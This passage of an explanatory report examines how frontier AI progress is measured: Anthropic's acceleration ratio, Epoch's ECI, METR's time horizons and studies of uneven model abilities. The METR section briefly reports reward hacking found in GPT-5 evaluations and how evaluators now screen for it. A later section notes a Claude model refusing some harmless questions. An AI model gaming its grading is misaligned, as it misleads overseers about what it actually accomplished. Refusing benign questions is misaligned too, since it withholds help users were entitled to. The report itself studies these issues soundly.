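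The range is so wide because very few models come after the break. The highest ratio came from a break at Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released 61 days before it announced Mythos Preview. With that break, the later slope depends almost entirely on the difference between two scores, divided by two months. An error of one point in that difference changes the later slope by 6 points a year, which changes the ratio by 0.4 because the earlier slope is about 15 points a year. The 95% intervals that Anthropic later published for its strongest models extend at least 4 points in each direction.

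Ho and colleagues, whose method Anthropic adapted, had already measured how often their procedure gives false alarms. In simulated data with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. With moderate noise, it detected a real doubling of speed within two to three months. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

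Their procedure counted a slope ratio above 2 as a detection. Anthropic's ratios range from one too low to count to one well above the threshold. The April 2024 speed-up fell just short, at 1.95, although later evidence supports it.

Anthropic considered the choice of tests its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It used the tests it regularly tracks, and acknowledged that this is also a selection. The ratio stayed fairly stable when the company removed families of tests or groups of models. However, most of the tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few results could help determine its score precisely, and its error bars were large.

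Results from later models left it unclear whether the pace had changed. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced. Its system card put it 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the error bars, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 was also on the old trend. Anthropic gave Opus 5, released in July 2026, a score of 162.1, which was above the line and statistically level with Mythos 5 at 161.3. The company called the picture inconclusive and did not see this as a further acceleration.

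None of these Opus models could change the ratio, because Anthropic calculates it using only models it classes as frontier models. It excluded even Opus 5, whose score was nominally the highest it had measured. The results fit a one-off step at least as well as a lasting change in the pace of progress. If it was a one-off step, Mythos Preview began a more capable line of models, while the Opus line continued at its old pace and then caught up in July.

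Anthropic's ratio also describes only Anthropic. In the Epoch AI data, Opus 4.5 was 4 points below the industry's trend line when it came out in November 2025, Opus 4.6 was 2 points below it the following February, and Fable 5 was within a point of it in June. Anthropic was therefore catching up with the industry's trend. The public record shows no comparable acceleration across the industry in those months. Anthropic attributed its jump to human research and concluded that AI had not doubled the speed of its progress.

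### How precise the top scores are

Anthropic's shortage of hard tests seems to conflict with a result from *The Price of Intelligence*, in which Zhu estimated the capability of 782 models. The estimates were more precise for the strongest models than for the weakest, although Zhu had expected saturation to make the strongest models' scores the least certain. The median standard error fell from 0.187 among the weakest fifth of models to 0.084 among the strongest fifth, in Zhu's units. Companies and leaderboards run strong models on more tests, which makes their estimates more precise.

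The two findings can both be right partly because they concern different groups. The strongest fifth of 782 models contains about 156, and most of them are not near the record. Plenty of tests still suit models somewhat below the frontier. Mythos Preview was a single model beyond the level of most of the tests Anthropic had.

Saturation also matters little under Zhu's assumptions. The method converts each score to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a right answer) and assumes the same amount of noise in every converted score. A score of 97% therefore carries as much information about a model as a score of 50% on an equally steep test. The current ECI assumes that noise shrinks near the ceiling, but the curve flattens faster, so high scores still measure capability less precisely, as on the invented 100-question test.

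Both patterns appear in the Epoch AI data of September 2026:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (February 2023) | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 | 9.3 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 | 5.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 6.4 |

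The intervals narrow as scores rise to about 150, then widen towards the record. Fixing GPT-5's score at 150 probably explains some of the narrowing there. Even so, the record holder's score is twice as uncertain as o3's, though much less uncertain than that of an old model that few people tested.

A measure of speed depends on the distances between models, which can change even when the ranking does not. Zhu's scale relied on ten benchmarks to connect older models with newer ones. Six of them behaved differently for models from different years, possibly because some models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders, but it cut the estimated price of an extra unit of capability by about half.

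The average capability of the models on sale rose by a similar amount whether or not the six benchmarks were included, which is somewhat reassuring about estimates of long-run progress. A claim that progress sped up in a particular quarter is less robust, because it depends on the gaps between the scores of a few neighbouring models. Two indices could rank every model in the same order and still disagree about whether progress sped up that quarter.

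### Explaining the trend, and joining old tests to new ones

Capability can rise because companies use more computation in training or because they use it better. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues assumed that

$$C = k\ln F + b$$

where $F$ is the amount of training computation, $k$ is the value of extra computation and $b$ is the quality of the methods. They estimated $k$ from families of models that share a training recipe and differ in size. It came to 0.168 on average, and among frontier models $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

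The uncertainty range for that factor is 1 to 50. Only three model families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama. The Llama 2 family implies a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family a factor of 20. This evidence cannot establish that better methods account for about half of the annual gain in capability, though they may well do so.

Training is secret for the models that matter most here. Costa audited the public evidence up to 12 August 2026, using 62 selected systems. Costa had planned to relate training computation to the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that an agent is predicted to succeed at half the time.

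Costa found training computation estimates for 43 systems and time horizons for 26, but only seven systems had both. All 35 open-weight systems had a computation estimate, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no computation estimate, including every closed system from 2026. These gaps follow companies' disclosure habits, so analysts cannot treat them as random. A line can be fitted to the seven complete cases, but they are clustered in time and were not chosen to represent the industry.

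The audit also found that most of the evidence comes from a few sources. METR's time-horizon programme produced 52 of the 71 substantive measurements (73%). Those results share tasks and methods, so they are not independent confirmations of a trend.

That percentage describes only Costa's collection, not AI testing in general. Costa picked systems for a planned analysis of computation and capability, calls the result an audit sample and lists four known systems it omits. The percentage also depends on the counting method. METR publishes time horizons for both 50% and 80% success, and two results for each of 26 systems would account for all 52. If each system counted once, METR's share would be 26 of 45, or 58%. Zhu's collection of 4,605 benchmark scores is much broader, but 40% of the scores on its ten connecting benchmarks came from the models' own developers.

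Replacing a test with a new version can also distort a trend. Seven systems had results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's time horizon, and Costa compared them on a logarithmic scale. A slope of 1 would mean every result changed by the same factor. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. By that estimate, a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Someone who joined the two series without adjusting for this would see faster growth partly because the test had changed.

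Costa also compared MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope across the six systems tested on both depended on how the scores were expressed: it was 0.976 in log-odds, 1.312 in percentages and 1.984 in logarithms of the scores. In the method of Ho and colleagues, the log-odds slope is the ratio of the two tests' steepness, so 0.976 would mean that they are almost equally steep. But six systems are too few to be sure. Costa calculates that comparisons of this size could reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1, and that detecting a 10% departure would take 23 to 31 shared systems.

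An index built from many tests can accommodate a new version of a test better than a single series can. It can include the old and new versions as separate tests and use models' scores on other tests to place both on the scale. This works less well when only the newest and strongest models take the new version, because those models may have few other informative scores.

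## Measuring the frontier by the length of tasks AI can finish

An index score has no natural unit, so a rise of 14 ECI points a year shows that models are improving but not what they can newly do. METR measures AI's work in a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost METR's chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

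The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects an agent to succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the agent runs or how long anyone can safely leave it to work alone. When an agent with a two-hour horizon completes a two-hour task, it typically does so several times faster than a person.

### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR starts with tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come from two collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and a set of short software tasks. Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where fixing one fault reveals the next.

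METR then pays people to attempt the tasks. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to a review of the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they earned extra for speed or success. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

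The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the length is $\sqrt{1 \times 4} = 2$ hours, where an ordinary average would give 2.5. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking that the task worked.

Next come the agents. METR puts a model in a scaffold, adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger test set. Each run ends in success or failure. METR plots these results against the logarithm of human time and fits an S-shaped curve:

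$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, and the slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls with each doubling of task length. When $t$ equals $h$, the formula gives a 50% chance of success.

To find the 80% horizon, set the probability to 0.8. The odds of success are then 4 to 1, so $\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)$ must equal $\ln 4$, and

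$$t_{80} = h \times 2^{-\ln 4/\beta}$$

A hypothetical agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6. Its 80% horizon is $\ln 4/0.6 \approx 2.3$ doublings below 8 hours, which is about a fifth as long, or 1.6 hours. The same curve predicts 65% success on 4-hour tasks, 35% on 16-hour tasks and 20% on 40-hour tasks.

The curve resembles the one behind the ECI, but METR takes a task's difficulty from how long humans need to finish it instead of from models' scores. METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of that time, which allows it to report a result in hours. Much of the criticism of the measure is about this assumption.

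When an agent is predicted to succeed 50% of the time, its chance of success on a particular task can still be much higher or lower. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, when it put the model's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the rest, so trying again would not have turned many of the failures into successes.

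### The seven-month doubling and its revision

The March 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

In January 2026, METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, which gave new estimates for 14 models using more tasks and different testing software. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. It had found that some of the old tasks were confusing, wrongly marked or easy to cheat on.

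| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
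| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The doubling time since 2019 is the same in both columns partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models. The trend from 2023 onwards became steeper because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose. The estimate for GPT-5 rose 55% although the model itself had not changed, while the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose 7%.

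Adding more long tasks made the results more precise, but they were still imprecise. Opus 4.5's 95% interval had run from under two hours to 21 hours, and in the new version it ran from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks, so the upper end of the scale depends mostly on estimates of how long people would take.

### How the models outgrew the tasks

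The new version was soon too easy as well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had come out in February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra did not take the figure literally, because the tests had few very long tasks and many of the human completion times were guesses. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026), which covers that winter, calls the 1.1 suite nearly saturated.

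On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting method that discourages extreme values. The mistake had affected its published measurements. On 8 May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

METR's results page had no newer entry in August 2026. It listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. METR doesn't explain why those three in particular lack one, but it gives general reasons for such gaps. Its staff time is limited, an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and it publishes a result only when the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. It tells readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

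Evaluators also have to check for cheating, or "reward hacking", in which a model gets a passing mark without doing the task as intended. METR found many cases when it tested GPT-5, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). It now uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to look for suspicious runs in every evaluation, and several reviewers examine the flagged runs before it settles the marks. A mistaken decision about a flagged run probably matters most on the longest tasks, where there are few other results to outweigh it.

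On 20 November 2026, METR released a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with far longer tasks than before. Most of the human times in the new task set are again estimates, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues say in the paper's full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, according to the update, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

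A working week is roughly 40 hours. In January, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026 and an 80th percentile of 40 hours, so the frontier seems to have reached the upper part of that range. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed and Faisal's report doesn't give the success rate behind the figure.

Press coverage of the update also misstated the original result. Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) both give the original chart's doubling time as about four months, but it was seven. Four months is close to the post-2023 rate in version 1.1, so a reader comparing the press figures would conclude that progress had barely sped up since the first chart.

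### The mix of tasks

GPT-5's 55% gain shows how much a horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR accepts this, and thinks the tasks it added probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It still considers the new set better overall, and enough so to justify the change in what it measures. METR calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks, so they account for some of this dependence, but they can't account for kinds of task that are missing from the set.

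As far as METR can tell, the choice of tasks affects the results more than the fitting method does. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), capping task length at eight hours lowered the 50% horizon by 10 to 15%. METR thought more complex models were unlikely to move the results outside the existing intervals, including models that allow a task to be harder or easier for AI than its human completion time suggests, but it had not yet explored them thoroughly.

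In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) later tried such a model on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Fithian used the AI results to estimate how difficulty changes with human time, rather than assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose at a nearly steady rate outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

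This weakens the case for a dramatic acceleration since 2023. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes in version 1.1, so a good part of the growth between them came from crossing the flat region. Growth since then can't have the same explanation, because it falls entirely outside that region. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, which is 2.4 doublings, or one about every 3.7 months. That estimate uses only two models, both with wide intervals.

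### The human stopwatch

METR's contractors start each task without prior context. An employee who already knows the software would often be faster, and METR says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need. It suggests treating a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

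However, the method also understates horizons because METR averages only the successful human attempts. A task that one person finishes in three hours and four people abandon counts as a three-hour task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) adjusted the data for failed attempts, and horizons rose by 28 to 47%. People also work at very different speeds. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so the horizon for Opus 4.5 could be anywhere from 2.3 to 12 hours.

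The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the trend line moves up or down without changing slope. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it does change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, those tasks would take a typical professional longer than the recorded times, and METR would be underestimating recent progress. The estimated times could cause the opposite error if the estimators exaggerate how long the longest tasks take.

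### Software and judgment

The tasks come mainly from software and related fields, where companies can train models on problems that a computer can mark. METR doesn't claim that a model with a two-hour horizon can do all intellectual work that takes people two hours. In a follow-up study of other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it.

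The November update addresses this objection more directly, with open-ended tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports some progress on the design task, with METR rating Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". There are still too few of these tasks to support a separate trend line.

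Real projects may be even harder. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI's time horizons on their staff's own work are many times shorter than those extrapolated from METR's chart.

### Why 50%?

Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, calls a 50% success rate on a six-hour task "essentially useless", because anyone who needs three such tasks in a row will rarely see all three succeed. If the tasks are independent, the chance is $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. Kirgis prefers METR's chart of the task lengths that models can complete with an 80% success rate, but even at that rate the chance of three successes is only 51%.

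METR replies that a time horizon at higher reliability is much harder to measure than one at 50%, the middle of the curve. The hypothetical agent with an 8-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of about two and a half minutes. Measuring that would take a large number of very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

METR also argues that the choice of success rate makes little difference to the trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Their growth rates will stay similar as long as the slope stays about the same. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is always a fifth of the 50% horizon. If the slope fell to 0.5, it would be about a seventh, and the 8-hour agent would have an 80% horizon of 70 minutes instead of 97. The length of tasks that models can do reliably could then grow more slowly than the 50% horizon. The 80% figures are also less certain.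 In its note on modelling assumptions, METR suggests that they should perhaps be about 20% higher, but finds it hard to rule out anything from no increase to a 50% increase.

The 80% horizon is the better guide for someone deciding whether to hand a task to an AI, though even that may be too long if mistakes are serious or hard to spot. The 50% horizon is better for comparing models, which is what METR mainly uses it for.

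### When would the horizon reach one month?

Forecasters often extend METR's line to a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, which was about five doublings short of one month ($\log_2(167/5.3) \approx 5$), so the forecast date depends on how long each doubling takes. The last column of the table starts instead from the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra, treated as a 50% horizon of 40 hours in mid-September 2026, which leaves about two doublings.

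| Doubling time | Basis | Starting from Opus 4.5 | Starting from GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Trend since 2019 | July 2028 | October 2027 |
| 131 days | Version 1.1, since 2023 | September 2027 | June 2027 |
| 110 days (3.6 months) | Reported in November 2026 | May 2027 | April 2027 |
| 89 days | Version 1.1, since 2024 | February 2027 | March 2027 |

Starting from Opus 4.5, the choice of trend moves the date by 17 months, even though every rate comes from METR's work. The date also depends on where in Opus 4.5's interval the projection starts. At 131 days per doubling, it ranges from April 2027 to January 2028. The dates in the last column are closer together because fewer doublings remain, but their starting point is a rounded figure from press coverage, based on a different set of tasks.

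All these dates depend on growth staying exponential. METR defends this assumption on the grounds that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. It has also seen no slowdown that would justify a curve that levels off. However, the comparison of curves includes no models released since then, and METR later measured much faster growth than the original seven-month trend implied.

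The dates are also for 50% success. With a slope of 0.6, an 80% horizon of one month would come 2.3 doublings later, or about seven months at the fastest of these rates and 15 at the slowest.

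## Whether there is one frontier or many

A single index score or time horizon can locate the frontier only if models' abilities rise together. If a model could improve greatly in mathematics without improving at anything else, each ability would have its own frontier, and "the most capable model" would mean little. Arguments for one frontier are based mostly on comparing AI models with one another, while arguments against it are based mostly on comparing them with people.

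### Why scores rise together

A model that does well on one test usually does well on others. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* compares how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation is 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relation. The median is 0.79 for pairs from the same field and 0.68 for pairs from different fields, so a mathematics test predicts the ranking on a coding test almost as well as another coding test would.

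Benchmarks agree partly because they compare models released years apart. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would rank Opus 4.5 higher. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years will correlate for this reason, and that results for recent models alone might correlate less.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to separate general ability from release date. Zhu used the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of 6 July 2026, where 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) had scores on all twelve benchmarks studied. Zhu applied factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying abilities, called factors, that could explain why scores vary together. A standard comparison with random data supported only one factor. When Zhu extracted three anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that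 the benchmarks share.

Release date explained about half of the differences between models on that first factor. Zhu then subtracted the part of every score that release date predicts, and the factor's share fell to 59.6%. A large general factor remains among models of the same age, but its size is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. The subtraction also removes real progress, since part of the improvement in newer models comes from developers learning to build better ones.

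The number of factors depends on the rule for counting them as well as on the data. Zhu lists earlier studies of language models that reported one, three and eight factors.

### Whether work benchmarks measure something else

Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks imitate paid work, such as writing professional documents or serving a bank's customers. Companies use scores on these benchmarks to choose models, so it matters whether the scores add any information to a general score. Zhu tested this in two ways and got opposite answers.

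The structural test checked whether the four work benchmarks form a factor of their own. Under the rule Zhu set in advance, a second factor counted only if its eigenvalue (a measure of how much variation it explains) was above 1.57, a level that random data of the same size rarely reach. The eigenvalue was 0.91, so by this rule there was no separate ability for work.

For the predictive test, Zhu hid one work benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Three factors explained 81%, and the confidence interval for the improvement excluded zero. Three factors also did better on seven of the eight benchmarks unrelated to work, so the information lost by using a single number is not specific to paid work.

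The tests disagree because they require different amounts of evidence. With only 96 configurations, a second factor must be large to stand out from noise, but even a small one can slightly improve predictions. Most likely, models differ mainly in general ability and a little in other ways. The small improvement in prediction is itself somewhat uncertain, because it reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, although those fitted the data less well. Zhu also hid the four work benchmarks one at a time, so the other three could always help predict the hidden one. Hiding all four at once would better show whether they add anything new, but Zhu did not do this.

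Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one candidate for the missing dimension. In the scores behind the ECI, a general component captured about half of the variance, and a second component was borderline significant. Models that scored high on the second component were good at operating computers and doing office tasks, but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, and the bottom five were GPT-5, o4-mini and three versions of GPT-4o. Those models are now old, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed a similar split between overall score and software engineering.

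Epoch AI offers two explanations for why there is a general component. In the "deep" case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are independent and rise together only because customers want all of them and companies work on them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

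The two explanations differ most about abilities that nobody trains for. Under the deep explanation, these improve anyway, whereas under the contingent one they improve only when somebody pays for the work, so a high index score would be a poor guide to them. An unusual test that no developer had prepared for could help decide between the explanations, but outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

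### The jagged frontier

The term "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment on people who used AI at work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues first circulated *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* in 2023, and it was published in *Organization Science* in March 2026, according to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute (2026). The experiment used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results are out of date as a measure of what AI can do.

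The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave about half of them 18 small tasks in developing and marketing a new shoe, and the other half a business case. Within each half, they randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it.

On the shoe tasks, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the work, worked 25.1% faster, and produced answers that human graders scored about 32% higher. The business case asked which of a company's brands had the most potential. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in the interview notes. Among consultants without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 plus training. The groups with AI still got higher marks for the coherence of their recommendations, which would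 have made their mistakes harder to notice.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the frontier jagged because the two assignments seemed about equally hard to people but fell on opposite sides of it. They had adjusted the business case over several rounds of pretests until GPT-4 did poorly on it. The experiment shows that such tasks existed and that experienced professionals did not recognise them, but a single task designed to be hard for GPT-4 cannot show how common they were.

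### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The fullest evidence for current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. Eighteen models tried every question six times, without tools.

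The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The stricter score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. For one question, if $c$ of the six tries were right, the chance that four tries drawn from them are all right is

$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

A model that fails once in six tries has $c=5$ and scores $5/15$, or 33%, where its ordinary score would be 83%. The family's score is the product of the results for its four questions. On this measure, the top five averaged 86%.

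| Model | Single try | All 16 right | All 16 right, maths and rule-following | All 16 right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |

If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers right in a row only 61% of the time ($0.97^{16}$). The top models do much better because they answer most questions correctly every time and make their mistakes on a few.

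Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks but use it inconsistently. Their evidence is that the top models got at least one of the 16 answers right in every family. This is a weak test, since one correct answer to any of four different questions is enough. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on individual questions suggest otherwise. It would fail about 2.1% of questions on all four tries and 2.5% at least once in four, so most of its remaining errors are on questions it gets wrong every time. Weaker models are less consistent, and across all 18 models about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right.

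An AI judge attributed 73% of all wrong answers to vision errors, most often a model misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. A second judge from another company put the share at 72%. More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with symbols. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55% to 98% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

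The table also bears on the second dimension among models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are level on the ECI, but they are 19 points apart on this exam and 28 points apart on its vision questions. Earlier Claude models were also weak at vision. A little of the gap is due to Fable 5.2 refusing to answer some harmless questions.

These figures overstate how often models fail at simple things in daily use, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. They screened the variants similarly. Human raters, working without calculators or other aids, got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the single-try scores of the leading models. Nobody tested people on repeated tries, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

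On this exam, models and people tend to make mistakes on different kinds of questions. Across all the original questions that Kelly and colleagues considered, people did worst on mathematics and rule-following (76%) and best on vision (84%). On the questions that were kept, models scored 98% on mathematics and rule-following and 83% on vision. Human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64 across 19 narrower categories, so models tended to score higher in the categories where people scored lower.

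Two other visual tests support this. *HumanSightBench* (2026) avoids the screening problem because it established that people could solve its 2,876 questions without considering how models performed on them. Models still showed consistent weaknesses. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models from the first half of 2026 on tasks such as counting the separate regions in an image. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85, and Claude Fable 5, which held the ECI record at the time, solved 3. Three people averaged 96%.

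The ECI uses an S-shaped curve on which a more capable person or model has a higher expected score on every test. Most people solve nearly all of the easier ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. No single capability score for people can therefore reproduce both results.

One version of the ECI estimates four abilities per model instead of one. Fitted to August 2026 data that included groups of people as test-takers, it placed the best models above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning. In abstract puzzles they were probably above the average person but below experts, and in long agentic tasks they were about level with a skilled generalist. This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did. But the table of scores was only 6% full, and the analysts got the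 same four abilities in every run only after adding assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were below the average person on puzzles.

### Putting a number on jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose an index of how far a model's strengths and weaknesses depart from the human pattern. They work at Google DeepMind, and their example uses two Gemini models. The first step is to standardise the model's score $x_i$ on each task against human results:

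$$z_i = \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the human average and $\sigma_i$ the human standard deviation, so $z_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below people. Next, they clip anything above 3 to 3 and anything below −3 to −3, because a computer's score on a task such as multiplication would otherwise swamp the rest. The jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of the clipped values $z'_i$ over $N$ tasks:

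$$J=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i-\bar z'\right)^2}$$

A model has an index of 0 if it is better than people by the same amount at everything, or worse by the same amount at everything. The example uses AIME, an American mathematics competition with 15 questions, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

| Task | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $z$ | Gemini 3 Pro | $z$ |
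|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mean of 1.99 and −1.02 is 0.49. Each value is 1.50 from the mean, so the index is 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, the mean is 1.38 and the index is 0.91, so by this measure the newer model is both more capable and less jagged.

Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and it cannot establish a trend. With two tasks, the index is half the gap between a model's scores on them. If both models scored the lower limit of −3 on a third task, the index would be 2.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, making the newer model the more jagged one.

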